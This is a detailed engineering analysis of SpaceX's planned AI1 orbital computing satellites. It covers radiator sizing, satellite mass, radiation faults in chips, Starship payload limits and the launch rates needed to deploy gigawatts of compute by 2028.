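Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. In a data centre, air or water carries it away. A vacuum carries away nothing, which is why a thermos flask keeps coffee hot, so a satellite can lose heat only by giving off infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

**P = ε × σ × A × T⁴**

P is the power radiated in watts and A the area of the surface in square metres. T is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε, the emissivity, says how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, for which it is 1. A flat panel radiates from both faces. At 330 K (57°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of panel sheds:

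**2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ = about 1,210 watts**

AI1's average of 120 kW would then need at least 100 square metres.

The panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought subtracts 137 watts per square metre for this, nearly all of it from direct sunlight on white paint that absorbs 9% of the light that hits it. It wrongly applies the same 9% to infrared from the Earth, although paint that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. But the total is still about right for a dawn–dusk orbit, where a radiator can stay edge-on to the Sun and avoid direct sunlight while both faces absorb heat from the Earth. With the infrared error corrected, the two faces together absorb about 125 watts per square metre of panel. With Forethought's 137 watts subtracted, a panel at 57°C sheds 1,073 watts per square metre, so AI1 needs 112 square metres.

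The published figure is up to 110 square metres. The close match suggests that SpaceX's engineers did much the same calculation. The 110 square metres must be the area of one face, because if it covered both, the panel would be only 55 square metres and would have to run at about 115°C, hotter than the chips it is supposed to cool.

Because of the fourth power in the law, a slightly warmer radiator can be a good deal smaller:

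| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed per square metre | Area for 120 kW | Area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 617 W | 195 m² | 243 m² |
| 40°C | 844 W | 142 m² | 178 m² |
| 57°C | 1,073 W | 112 m² | 140 m² |
| 80°C | 1,450 W | 83 m² | 103 m² |

The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. According to Forethought, modern processors slow themselves down at 83 to 85°C, and the liquid that cools them has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. It concludes that the coolant can be at 40 to 60°C. Patel assumed that chips could reach 90°C and that the temperature would drop 30 degrees between chip and radiator, which also gives 60°C. AI1's radiator would have to average about 58°C to shed 120 kW, so the design is near the top of the practical range. If the radiator's paint darkened or part of a cooling loop failed, the satellite would have to slow its chips. A heat pump, like the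 one in a refrigerator, could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Forethought thought the benefit didn't justify the trouble.

The International Space Station, which sceptics often cite, is a poor guide to cooling AI1 because its radiators run almost 100 degrees colder. The station's cooling system sheds about 70 kW from 422 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 166 watts per square metre, against nearly 1,100 for AI1, and most of the difference comes from temperature. The station's coolant leaves its radiators at about −40°C, and the calculation above gives 165 watts per square metre for a panel that cold. The close match is partly luck, since the rest of the station's panel is warmer than its outlet.

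SpaceX also says that its satellites will need a tenth as much power for cooling as data centres do. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta, which run some of the most efficient sites on the ground, use 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling. A tenth of that share would give AI1's pumps about 1 kW. This seems achievable, as the pumps only have to push liquid round a loop. Keeping the loop working for five years without a repair is harder, and SpaceX plans spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, the fast grains of rock that could puncture the loop.

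*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes doing without the long loops by spreading the chips across the solar array, so that each panel both gathers light and sheds heat. The energy balance supports this. An array that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.85 settles at about 44°C when it sends away 250 watts per square metre as electricity. If chips on its back turn that electricity into heat on the spot, the array warms to about 63°C, before counting heat from the Earth. That is a little hot but close to what chips can stand, and the satellite needs no separate radiator. SpaceX has chosen a more conventional layout for AI1, which lets it fit computing modules from any supplier.

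### Why the average is lower than the peak

*STARMIND* doesn't explain why AI1 averages 120 kW when it can draw 150. Cooling explains the gap much better than shadow, which would only reduce the average to 96% of 150 kW, or 144 kW. With 110 square metres of radiator, AI1 can shed 120 kW at 58°C, but shedding 150 kW would take about 75°C, which is too hot for today's chips to run for long. The satellite could draw 150 kW in bursts while its coolant and structure warmed up. An extra 30 kW would warm half a tonne of metal and liquid by 10 degrees in about three minutes.

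The power supply supports the same conclusion. Quartz gives the whole array's output as 150 kW, so at peak the computers would use all of it and leave none for pumps, lasers and thrusters, unless a battery helped. Patel added 10% to the computing power for such equipment. With that allowance, AI1 would need 132 kW to run 120 kW of computing, which a new array can supply.

A less favourable explanation for the two figures is that the array ages. An array that starts at 150 kW and loses 8% of its output a year averages 123 kW over five years, so SpaceX may have meant 120 kW as a lifetime average. The satellite would then do less computing as it aged. Quartz describes 120 kW as the satellite's sustained power and 150 kW as a burst, which fits the cooling limits better.

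Whichever is right, a GB300 rack on an AI1 would run at about 86% of its full power on average.

### Array and radiator area for each gigawatt

An AI1 satellite carries 150 kW of solar panels for 120 kW of average computing, so each gigawatt of computing needs 1.25 GW of peak solar power. The areas below are based on 8,333 satellites per gigawatt of computing, each with 600 square metres of solar array and 110 square metres of radiator.

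| New orbital compute per month | Peak solar power per month | Solar array per month | Radiator per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.25 GW | 5 km² | 0.9 km² |
| 2 GW | 2.5 GW | 10 km² | 1.8 km² |
| 4 GW | 5 GW | 20 km² | 3.7 km² |

If SpaceX sized the arrays to deliver 120 kW after five years of ageing, the solar figures would rise by about a fifth. If the panels produced only the 196 watts per square metre that Forethought calculated for Starlink V3, the array areas would rise by more than a quarter.

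SpaceX already flies more solar panels than anyone else, but far fewer than orbital computing on the forecast scale would need. It launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, by Forethought's count. If each had the 105 square metres of panels that Google's researchers estimate for the v2 mini, the year's total was about 0.26 square kilometres. Launching even 1 GW of computing a month would take 60 square kilometres of panels a year, about 230 times the 2025 total. At 4 GW a month, SpaceX would have to launch more than twice the 2025 total every day.

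### What companies have tested in orbit

The most recent results come from Google's Suncatcher prototype, a refrigerator-sized satellite built with the Earth-imaging company Planet and launched on 1 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reported that it flew on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Vandenberg in California. The satellite carries four TPUs, Google's AI chips. At the end of October, one of them ran Google's Gemma 4 model and sent a haiku back to Earth. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

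The prototype is tiny compared with AI1. It generates up to 1 kW and can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. Stanciuc attributes the short run time to limited power, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, gives 15 minutes and attributes it to the cooling system, which uses heat pipes and radiators. Both could be right, since the model ran on stored solar energy and the satellite may need the pause to recharge as well as to cool down. Google has shown that a TPU can survive a launch and work in orbit, but not yet that one can run there around the clock.

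The results on heat and radiation are still to come. Google planned to start those tests in November and continue its experiments for about a year. It plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them.

The best evidence on radiation so far comes from tests on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a TPU and its host computer in a proton beam at a laboratory in Davis, California, and ran AI software on them as the dose built up. They expected hardware behind a centimetre of aluminium to receive about 750 rad over five years in orbit. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and one chip received 15,000 rad without lasting damage. Gradual damage therefore looks manageable for a five-year mission.

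Sudden errors are more common. A particle can flip a bit and corrupt a calculation without setting off any alarm, and the team saw about one silent error of this kind for every 17 rad. That is about nine a year for each chip in orbit, or one in some three million answers if the chip gives one answer a second. If Nvidia's processors behaved the same way, an AI1 with 72 of them would make almost two silent errors a day. These errors hardly matter for a chatbot, where most would spoil one answer at worst. They matter more in training, where one bad number can spread through a model. The team said this needed more study.

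Forethought is too optimistic about a related fault, memory errors that the chip detects but can't correct. It expects 0.01 to 0.1 a year for each processor. Google's researchers counted one for every 44 rad in the proton beam, which comes to more than three a year for each processor in orbit. Their measurement is more trustworthy than Forethought's estimate, though it covers only one type of chip and no cosmic rays. Each of these errors halted the test program, so an AI1 would have to restart work on one of its processors several times a week. Software can handle these restarts, as it already does in large clusters on the ground.

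Other companies put computing satellites in orbit earlier. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kg satellite with an Nvidia H100 in 2025 and ran a Google model on it. In April, NPR (2026) reported that the company planned to launch a second satellite in October, with about 8 kW of power. That would be about a fifteenth of AI1's average power. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 operating satellites and has run Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

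These satellites show that AI chips can work in orbit at around a kilowatt. Nobody has yet reported running a rack of over 100 kW there with a pumped radiator large enough to cool it. The first AI1 would have to do this, at more than a hundred times Suncatcher's power. If it flies in the third quarter of 2027, its engineers will learn within days whether the cooling works and within months how fast the panels age. They would need more than two years to discover that a pump tends to fail in its third year. To meet Musk's date, SpaceX would have to build tens of thousands of copies before the first one had spent much more than a year in orbit.

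## Satellite mass and the number of launches needed

The number of launches those satellites need depends on how much computing each rocket can carry. That is the rocket's payload in tonnes multiplied by the satellites' specific power, the kilowatts of computing they provide per tonne of their total mass. Musk uses 100 tonnes and 100 kW per tonne, which gives 10 MW per launch. SpaceX used the same specific power in its January 2026 application to the US Federal Communications Commission for a million satellites, where it calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing each year.

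Both figures are still goals. SpaceX's announced AI1 design falls well short of 100 kW per tonne, and Starship's loads so far have probably each weighed about half the 100-tonne goal.

### How much an AI1 weighs

SpaceX gives AI1's "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kW per ton but doesn't state its mass. The satellite weighs 2.1 tonnes if that figure is based on its peak power of 150 kW, or 1.7 tonnes if it is based on its average power of 120 kW. TechSpot (2026) quotes both powers beside the 70 kW figure without making clear which one applies. Both masses would be about a tenth lower if SpaceX meant American tons of 907 kg.

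The number of satellites per rocket supports the heavier reading. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026), an assessment on an independent blog about Musk's companies, says SpaceX expects each Starship to carry 30 to 50 AI1s. If they make up a 100-tonne load, each weighs 2 to 3.3 tonnes. At 1.7 tonnes each, the same load would contain 58 satellites, more than SpaceX expects, though the rocket may run out of room before it reaches 100 tonnes.

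The design has also grown since SpaceX first announced it. In July, Musk raised its peak power to about 250 kW, with help from batteries, and its average to about 160 kW, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). In October, he said the solar arrays alone would produce more than 250 kW, about a fifth more than the International Space Station's, according to Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026). Jin gives an average power of 160 to 210 kW and a wingspan of over 75 m.

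If the larger satellite still produces 70 kW of peak power per tonne, it weighs about 3.6 tonnes. A 100-tonne load would then hold 28 of them and provide 4.5 to 5.9 MW of average computing power, compared with 5.5 MW from 46 of the original satellites at 2.1 tonnes each. The upgrade therefore reduces the number of satellites SpaceX has to build, to 6,250 or fewer per gigawatt, but hardly changes the number of launches. The calculations below use the original 120 kW.

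AI1's radiator is about the right size for its heat load, and no physical law keeps a satellite below 70 kW per tonne. Kennedy reports that outside engineers think AI1's mass and heat figures exceed known physics by a wide margin, but that claim is too strong. The disagreement is really about how light SpaceX can make the panels, radiators and computers.

### A mass budget for 120 kW

Solar arrays are probably the heaviest part of the satellite. According to rough figures Dwarkesh Patel collected from engineers, most missions fly arrays that produce about 30 watts per kilogram, the state of the art is 150, and some companies are aiming for 500 with thin films. AI1's 150 kW array would weigh 5 tonnes at 30 watts per kilogram and 1 tonne at 150. Patel's calculation assumed 200, which gives 750 kg. At that weight, the whole array, including its hinges, wiring and the frame that unfolds it, would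 weigh 1.25 kg per square metre, about as much as a sheet of aluminium half a millimetre thick.

Estimates for radiators vary even more. Patel assumed aluminium panels that shed 320 watts per kilogram, so 120 kW would take 375 kg. Forethought estimates 170 to 360 watts per kilogram for carbon-fibre panels, including the coolant loops. But Forethought puts the radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested on the ground at only about 90 watts per kilogram. The space station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13. At that rate, AI1's cooling system would weigh more than 9 tonnes.

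The computers could weigh anything from 100 kg to more than a tonne, depending on how much of a normal rack SpaceX keeps.

Patel allowed a quarter of the satellite's mass for the chassis. In the budget below, that quarter also covers everything else: the frame, thrusters, laser links, control electronics and a small battery. The thrusters need little propellant. Raising a satellite from 300 to 600 km and bringing it down again at the end of its life takes a change in speed of about 350 metres per second, or perhaps 400 with drag and debris avoidance included. Starlink's electric thrusters expel argon at about 25 km per second, so the propellant would be less than 2% of the satellite's mass, or about 35 kg for AI1. Drag is low because, in a dawn–dusk orbit, the array faces sideways towards the Sun and meets the thin air edge-on.

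The three designs in the table use progressively heavier parts. All have a 150 kW array and 120 kW of average computing.

| Part | Light design | Middle design | Heavy design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 750 kg (200 W/kg) | 1,000 kg (150 W/kg) | 1,500 kg (100 W/kg) |
| Radiator, coolant and pumps | 375 kg (320 W/kg) | 690 kg (175 W/kg) | 1,330 kg (90 W/kg) |
| Computing hardware | 100 kg | 300 kg | 1,130 kg |
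| Frame, thrusters, lasers and the rest | 410 kg | 660 kg | 1,320 kg |
| **Total** | **1.6 tonnes** | **2.7 tonnes** | **5.3 tonnes** |
| **Specific power** | **73 kW per tonne** | **45 kW per tonne** | **23 kW per tonne** |

The light design, which uses Patel's optimistic figures, has a mass close to the lower of the two possible masses for AI1. SpaceX's claim is therefore possible, but only if almost every part is as light as Patel hoped. A 100-tonne load would hold 37 satellites of the middle design, within the expected 30 to 50.

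Outside estimates mostly resemble the heavy design. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that solar arrays, batteries and radiators alone would weigh 29.4 kg for each kilowatt of computing. The complete satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, or 17 to 29 kW per tonne. A 120 kW satellite would therefore weigh 4.1 to 7.1 tonnes. AI1's arrays, batteries and radiators would account for 3.5 tonnes, much more than the whole satellite would weigh by SpaceX's figures.

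Scaled to 120 kW, Turyshev's array covers 677 square metres, slightly more than AI1's 600. The radiator is much larger, at 300 square metres against 110, so each square metre sheds 400 watts instead of nearly 1,100. Turyshev's arrays, batteries and radiators are also heavier, together averaging 3.6 kg per square metre of panel, against 1.6 kg for the arrays and radiators of the light design. Turyshev also requires the satellite to deliver full power at the end of its life, while AI1's published figures seem to describe a new satellite.

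*The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026), a Universe Today article on Turyshev's study, gives a mass of about 5 tonnes for a 100 kW satellite, or 20 kW per tonne. A satellite this size might weigh more than a tenth as much as a 1 MW one, because some parts don't shrink in proportion to the power.

Two other studies support this. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of launching a 30.5 kW cluster at $1.6 million and the price of a Falcon 9 launch at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. These figures imply that the cluster has a mass of 0.9 to 1.1 tonnes, or 27 to 34 kW per tonne. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches carry about 4 GW, or 3.65 MW each. If each launch carries the 150 tonnes that Forethought expects of a fully reusable Starship, that is 24 kW per tonne.

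SpaceX's Starlink satellites offer another comparison, although their power runs antennas instead of AI chips. The Starlink V2 Mini weighs about 800 kg, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Deploys First Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship Flight 13* (2026), and has 28 kW of solar power, or 35 kW per tonne. Patel gives about 50 kW per tonne for Starlink, but a 28 kW satellite would have to weigh only 560 kg to reach that. The newer Starlink V3 weighs about 2 tonnes and generates roughly 50 kW, or 25 kW per tonne.

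AI1 would therefore have to generate three times as much power as a V3 at nearly the same mass. SpaceX can leave out most of the large antennas that a V3 uses to connect to customers, because AI1 sends its results by laser through Starlink, but SpaceX has to add a rack of computers and a far larger cooling system.

The first satellites' mass is probably best estimated at 2 to 3 tonnes each. SpaceX has built thousands of satellites, so its figures for solar panel mass deserve more trust than a general model's. But it has no comparable experience with 110-square-metre radiators, and satellites often gain mass between announcement and launch.

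### What 100 kW per tonne would require

At Musk's working figure, a 120 kW satellite can weigh only 1.2 tonnes. An ordinary rack of 72 Nvidia processors from the GB200 generation weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the computers alone would exceed the limit before SpaceX added any panels or radiators. A Starlink V3, which has a third of AI1's solar power, also weighs well over 1.2 tonnes.

Much of a rack's mass is useless in orbit. Its steel frame is built to stand on a floor and let technicians slide out heavy trays. SpaceX could remove the frame, rails, doors and tray casings. It could also remove the power supplies that convert alternating current from the grid, since solar panels produce direct current, though it would still need lighter converters to supply the right voltage. The processors, memory, circuit boards and switches would have to stay, as would the liquid-cooled metal plates that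 draw heat from the chips. The new frame could be thinner, but it would have to survive the shaking and acceleration of launch.

Patel had heard that a GB200 rack stripped of its cooling equipment weighs around 100 kg. This seems too low for hardware that is ready to fly. It allows less than 1.4 kg for each of the 72 processors, including its share of the circuit boards, central processors, switches and copper cable, and the cooling plates would add to that. Forethought assumes much smaller savings, with servers 17% lighter than on Earth in its median scenario and 54% lighter in its most optimistic one. Applied to the whole rack, those cuts leave about 1,130 and 630 kg. Forethought may be too cautious, because SpaceX isn't planning to fly an ordinary rack. NVIDIA (2026) calls the system for the first Starmind satellite "optimized". The 300 kg in the middle design is a guess between these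 extremes.

With 300 kg of computers, a 1.2-tonne satellite becomes very hard to build. The frame and other equipment take another 300 kg, a quarter of the total mass. The radiator takes 220 kg even at 2 kg per square metre, including its coolant. That leaves 380 kg for 600 square metres of solar array. The array would have to produce nearly 400 watts per kilogram, more than two and a half times Patel's figure for the state of the art. With only 100 kg of computers, it would still have to produce about 260 watts per kilogram.

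Musk may mean peak power. The satellite could then weigh 1.5 tonnes, and if 300 kg of that were computers, its solar array would need to produce about 250 watts per kilogram. But each tonne would provide an average of only 80 kW for computing, so a 100-tonne load would provide 8 MW instead of 10 MW.

SpaceX might do better by spreading the chips across the solar array, as *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes. A single structure would then hold the cells, chips and radiator, and the satellite would need no heavy cables to carry power from distant panels. The proposed cells produce up to 370 watts per square metre, so the satellite would reach 100 kW per tonne if its total mass averaged 3.7 kg per square metre. That looks achievable for a panel with thin chips and no pumps, but SpaceX would have little time to design, test and mass-produce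 such a satellite before the end of 2028.

So 100 kW per tonne is a reasonable goal for a later generation and a poor basis for estimating launches in 2028.

### What Starship can carry

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in May that the current version of Starship, V3, can carry up to 100 tonnes, compared with 35 for the previous version. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to carry 150 tonnes, and one that SpaceX doesn't try to recover to carry 200, because a Ship that returns has to save fuel for landing. SpaceX has said that a later version, Block 4, will carry 200 tonnes.

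Patel assumed 150 tonnes per launch, Musk's target at the time, and calculated a specific power of 85 kW per tonne. That gives nearly 13 MW per launch, which Patel rounded down to about 10. The 85 kW includes a tenth for lasers and other equipment, so the computing alone gets 77 kW per tonne, or 11.6 MW per launch. If a future Starship carries 150 tonnes, SpaceX can reach 10 MW per launch with satellites that provide only 67 kW per tonne.

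Starship's actual loads have been smaller. On Flight 13 in July, it released 20 Starlink V3 satellites. On Flight 14, on 28 September, it put satellites into orbit for the first time, 26 of them according to Kennedy. At about 2 tonnes per satellite, the two loads weighed roughly 40 and 52 tonnes. Companies often fly less than the maximum on test flights, so Starship may already be able to carry more. A full batch is apparently 60 satellites, since Basenor gives a capacity of 60 terabits per second for a batch and one for each satellite. At 2 tonnes each, these would weigh 120 tonnes, so SpaceX needs either lighter satellites or a rocket that can carry more to fly a full batch.

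How much a rocket can carry also depends on the orbit. Rocket companies normally quote payloads for roughly eastward launches, which gain speed from the Earth's rotation. A dawn–dusk orbit passes close to the poles and runs slightly against the rotation. From SpaceX's site in southern Texas, the rocket must supply roughly 490 metres per second more to reach it than to launch due east.

The extra speed needed to reach a dawn–dusk orbit could reduce Starship's payload by more than a third. It reduces the total mass that reaches orbit by about 14%, assuming that the Ship burns 1,550 tonnes of propellant on the way up. If the Ship weighs 170 tonnes with its landing fuel, a 100-tonne payload brings the total to 270 tonnes, and 14% of that is about 38 tonnes. The Ship gets no lighter, so the whole reduction has to come out of the payload. Starship V3 would carry only about 60 tonnes of satellites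 to a dawn–dusk orbit. By the same estimate, the 200-tonne version would carry about 150 tonnes.

These results are approximate, and the Ship's true mass could change them by several tonnes. SpaceX could also use a less demanding orbit, but its satellites would then spend more time in Earth's shadow and need heavy batteries.

### Why the payload bay may fill up first

A rocket can run out of room before it reaches its weight limit, and satellites with huge folded panels make this likely. SpaceX has advertised about 1,000 cubic metres of payload space on Starship. For the 83 satellites needed for 10 MW to fit, each would have to fold into 12 cubic metres, even if they packed together without gaps.

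AI1 would probably need more than that. If each folded layer of its solar array is 1.5 cm thick, including hinges and padding, the array's 600 square metres would fill 9 cubic metres. The radiator is likely to be thicker because it contains tubes of coolant. At 3 cm, its 110 square metres would fill another 3.3 cubic metres. The computers, frame and thrusters might take 2.5 to 3 cubic metres. The total is about 15 cubic metres, so the bay could in theory hold 66 satellites. If the curved walls, the nose and the release mechanism leave only two-thirds of the space usable, it could hold 44.

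The thicknesses are guesses, but the plans for Starlink V3 support the conclusion. SpaceX plans to fit 60 V3 satellites in the same space, each with 257 square metres of panels. Each AI1 has more than twice that panel area, plus radiators, so 83 of them probably would not fit. If folded volume grew in proportion to solar array area, only about 26 AI1s would fit.

Starship also limits a satellite's shape. It releases Starlink satellites one at a time through a narrow slot in its side, so each has to fold into a flat slab. A standard server rack is more than two metres tall and over half a metre wide, so SpaceX would have to spread the rack's boards across the slab or cut a larger door, which would weaken the hull and add weight.

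If volume is the limit, lighter satellites don't reduce the number of launches. Forty-four satellites at Musk's figure of 1.2 tonnes each would weigh only 53 tonnes, so the rocket would carry 5.3 MW of computing but only about half the weight it can lift. A more powerful Starship would help only if it also had a larger payload bay. Thinner panels, or cells that convert more of the sunlight, would help more than further savings in weight.

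### Satellites and launches per month

The table combines these masses and payloads. All the rows use 120 kW satellites except Turyshev's, which uses 100 kW satellites. The Forethought row uses the 3.65 MW per launch implied by its slow scenario, equal to about 30 satellites of 120 kW.

| Assumption | Satellites per launch | Computing per launch | Launches for 1 GW a month | Launches for 2 GW a month | Launches for 4 GW a month |
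|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's figures: 100 tonnes at 100 kW per tonne | 83 | 10 MW | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| AI1 at 1.7 tonnes, 100-tonne payload | 58 | 7.0 MW | 144 | 287 | 575 |
| AI1 at 2.1 tonnes, 100-tonne payload | 46 | 5.5 MW | 181 | 362 | 725 |
| Middle design, 100-tonne payload | 37 | 4.4 MW | 225 | 450 | 901 |
| Forethought's slow scenario | 30 | 3.65 MW | 274 | 548 | 1,096 |
| AI1 at 2.1 tonnes, 60-tonne payload | 28 | 3.4 MW | 298 | 595 | 1,190 |
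| Turyshev's satellite at 5 tonnes, 100-tonne payload | 20 | 2.0 MW | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| *Satellites needed per month, at 120 kW each* | | | *8,333* | *16,667* | *33,333* |

For 2028, the two rows with AI1 at 2.1 tonnes are the most useful because they use SpaceX's own figures for the satellite and the rocket it flies now, with and without the penalty for a dawn–dusk orbit. On these figures, 1 GW would take about 180 to 300 launches a month, or six to ten a day. 4 GW, the most likely rate of building on Earth by then, would take 725 to 1,190 a month, or 24 to 39 a day. Musk's 10 MW per launch is therefore too optimistic by a factor of two to three.

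SpaceX could manage with fewer launches if Block 4 were in regular service by then. With a capacity of 150 tonnes to a dawn–dusk orbit, each Block 4 could lift 70 AI1s by weight, or 8.4 MW, so putting up 1 GW a month would take 119 launches a month. But the bay probably couldn't hold 70 satellites unless SpaceX enlarged it.

The number of launches depends most on specific power. Estimates run from 17 kW per tonne, the bottom of Turyshev's range, to Musk's 100 kW per tonne, a difference that changes the number of launches nearly sixfold. Payload per launch matters almost as much. It varies about fourfold, from the roughly 52 tonnes carried on Flight 14 to the 200 tonnes planned for Block 4.

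No single part of the satellite has nearly as large an effect. In the middle design, switching from the light radiator to the heavy one raises the total mass by about 60%, the same switch for the computers raises it by a similar amount, and for the solar array by about 40%. SpaceX therefore has to make all three light to come anywhere near Musk's figure.

The table assumes that every launch succeeds and every satellite works. If one satellite in 20 failed before it began computing, all the figures would rise by about 5%.

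Launching 170,000 satellites four at a time would take 42,500 Falcon 9 launches, or 8,500 a year for five years. Tomaswick, drawing on Turyshev's study, gives a much lower total of almost 9,000 launches over five years for 170,000 to 461,000 satellites. That is roughly the number needed each year, even for the smallest fleet.

Adding 1 GW a month for a year would take 100,000 satellites, and adding 4 GW a month would take 400,000. Estimates cited by Nishball and colleagues of how many satellites low Earth orbit can hold range from about 100,000 to more than a million. At about 2.1 tonnes each, 100,000 AI1s would weigh about 214,000 tonnes. Musk said this summer that SpaceX puts roughly 2,500 tonnes into orbit a year, so even 1 GW a month would require launching about 86 times as much.

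In these calculations, replacing old satellites would eventually take as many launches as adding new ones does now. Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations* estimates that maintaining a fleet of a million could take about ten Starship launches a day. That figure is about right if satellites last five or six years and each rocket carries 50. Replacement makes little difference to a forecast for 2028, because satellites that SpaceX launches in late 2027 would not reach the end of a five-year life until late 2032.

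## Starship's launch rate now and the growth required

SpaceX has launched Starship four times in 2026 and plans a fifth flight for mid-December, so the rocket flies less than once a month. By Musk's figures, putting 1 GW of computing into orbit each month would take 100 launches a month. With the AI1 satellite as announced, 4 GW would take 725 to 1,190 launches.

### Starship's flights in 2026

All four flights used the current version, V3, and a new launch pad at Starbase, SpaceX's site on the southern Texas coast. The booster lifts the rocket off the ground, and the Ship carries the satellites the rest of the way to orbit.

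| Flight | Date | Payload | What happened to the booster | What happened to the Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | 20 dummy satellites and 2 modified Starlinks | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 13 | 24 July | 20 Starlink V3s | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 14 | 28 September | 26 Starlink V3s | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 15 | 13 November | 26 Starlink V3s | Controlled splashdown after an abandoned catch | Landed in the tower's arms on 14 November |

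The first two flights deliberately stopped just short of orbit. On Flight 12, some of the booster's engines failed to fire for its return, according to WNYC's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026).

Starship's Flight 14 was the first to reach orbit and the first to deliver working satellites. SpaceX did not plan to recover either stage and chose to carry less than a full load, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026). SpaceX brought the Ship down after fewer than two of six planned orbits because an engine had shut down early during the climb.

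For Flight 15, SpaceX planned for the first time to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The booster set off a low-fuel alarm and diverted to the Gulf of Mexico. The Ship released its satellites, stayed in orbit overnight and returned to Starbase. The flight lasted 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

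Flight 16 will launch no earlier than 16 December with another 26 Starlink V3s (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). A launch that day would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet between two Starship launches (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). The previous shortest was 37 days, in autumn 2024.

SpaceX still has to show that it can fly either stage again quickly. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, counts only two reflights of a Starship booster, both by older models, 131 and 221 days after their first flights. SpaceX has not yet recovered a V3 booster, according to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. No Ship has flown twice, and Starship has not carried anything close to its rated 100 tonnes.

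### How fast the launch rate would have to grow

Flights 14 and 15 were 46 days apart, a rate of 0.66 launches a month. The table shows how often that rate would have to double over the 25 months from mid-November 2026 to mid-December 2028.

| Launches per month in December 2028 | What it would deliver | Increase from today | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 GW, on Musk's figures | 151 times | 7.2 | 3.5 |
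| 200 | 2 GW, on Musk's figures | 302 times | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 4 GW, on Musk's figures | 605 times | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 725 | 4 GW, with AI1 and a 100-tonne payload | 1,096 times | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,190 | 4 GW, with AI1 and a 60-tonne payload | 1,798 times | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The deadline for launches is earlier, because satellites count only once they are working. If they take two months after launch to start working, the launch rate has to reach 100 a month by October 2028, which means doubling every 3.2 months.

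Even the easiest case in the table leaves SpaceX little time to learn from its flights. It would make about 500 by December 2028, half of them in the last three and a half months. Engineers who found a fault on the hundredth flight would have about eight months to fix it before the rate reached 100 a month.

The gaps between this year's flights have been 63, 66 and 46 days, and the next should be 33. From the 63-day gap to the 33-day one, the launch rate doubles about every five and a half months. If that growth continued for two more years, SpaceX would be launching about 19 Starships a month in December 2028. That would put only 0.1 GW of AI1s into orbit each month, or 0.19 GW using Musk's figure of 10 MW per launch.

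Four gaps are a small sample, and one of them depends on a launch that hasn't happened yet. The annual totals are less encouraging. Starship flew twice in 2023, four times in 2024 and five times in 2025, and it will fly at most five times in 2026. SpaceX lost much of this year to the change of version, as 221 days passed between the last flight of the old Starship and the first flight of the new one. It plans another change, to the 200-tonne Block 4, and a similar pause in 2027 or 2028 would use up more than a quarter of the time left.

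### Falcon 9's growth

Falcon 9, SpaceX's smaller rocket, is the best precedent for a fast rise in launches. In 2025 it flew 165 times, or nearly 14 times a month, and accounted for about 52% of the world's orbital launches, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026).

Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and launched eight times in 2016, about Starship's present rate. It reached 165 launches a year nine years later, in 2025. SpaceX's Falcon rockets together launched 26 times in 2020, 61 times in 2022 and 96 times in 2023. The fastest growth of the past decade was from 8 launches in 2016 to 18 in 2017, a rate that doubles launches in about ten months, though an explosion on the pad had reduced the 2016 total. From 2020 to 2025, launches took almost two years to double.

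To reach 100 launches a month by the end of 2028 at a steady rate of growth, Starship would have to match Falcon 9's 2025 pace by February 2028, then multiply that pace by seven in ten months. That would be a rate of 1,200 launches a year, more than four times the 286 orbital launches made worldwide in 2026 up to 5 December.

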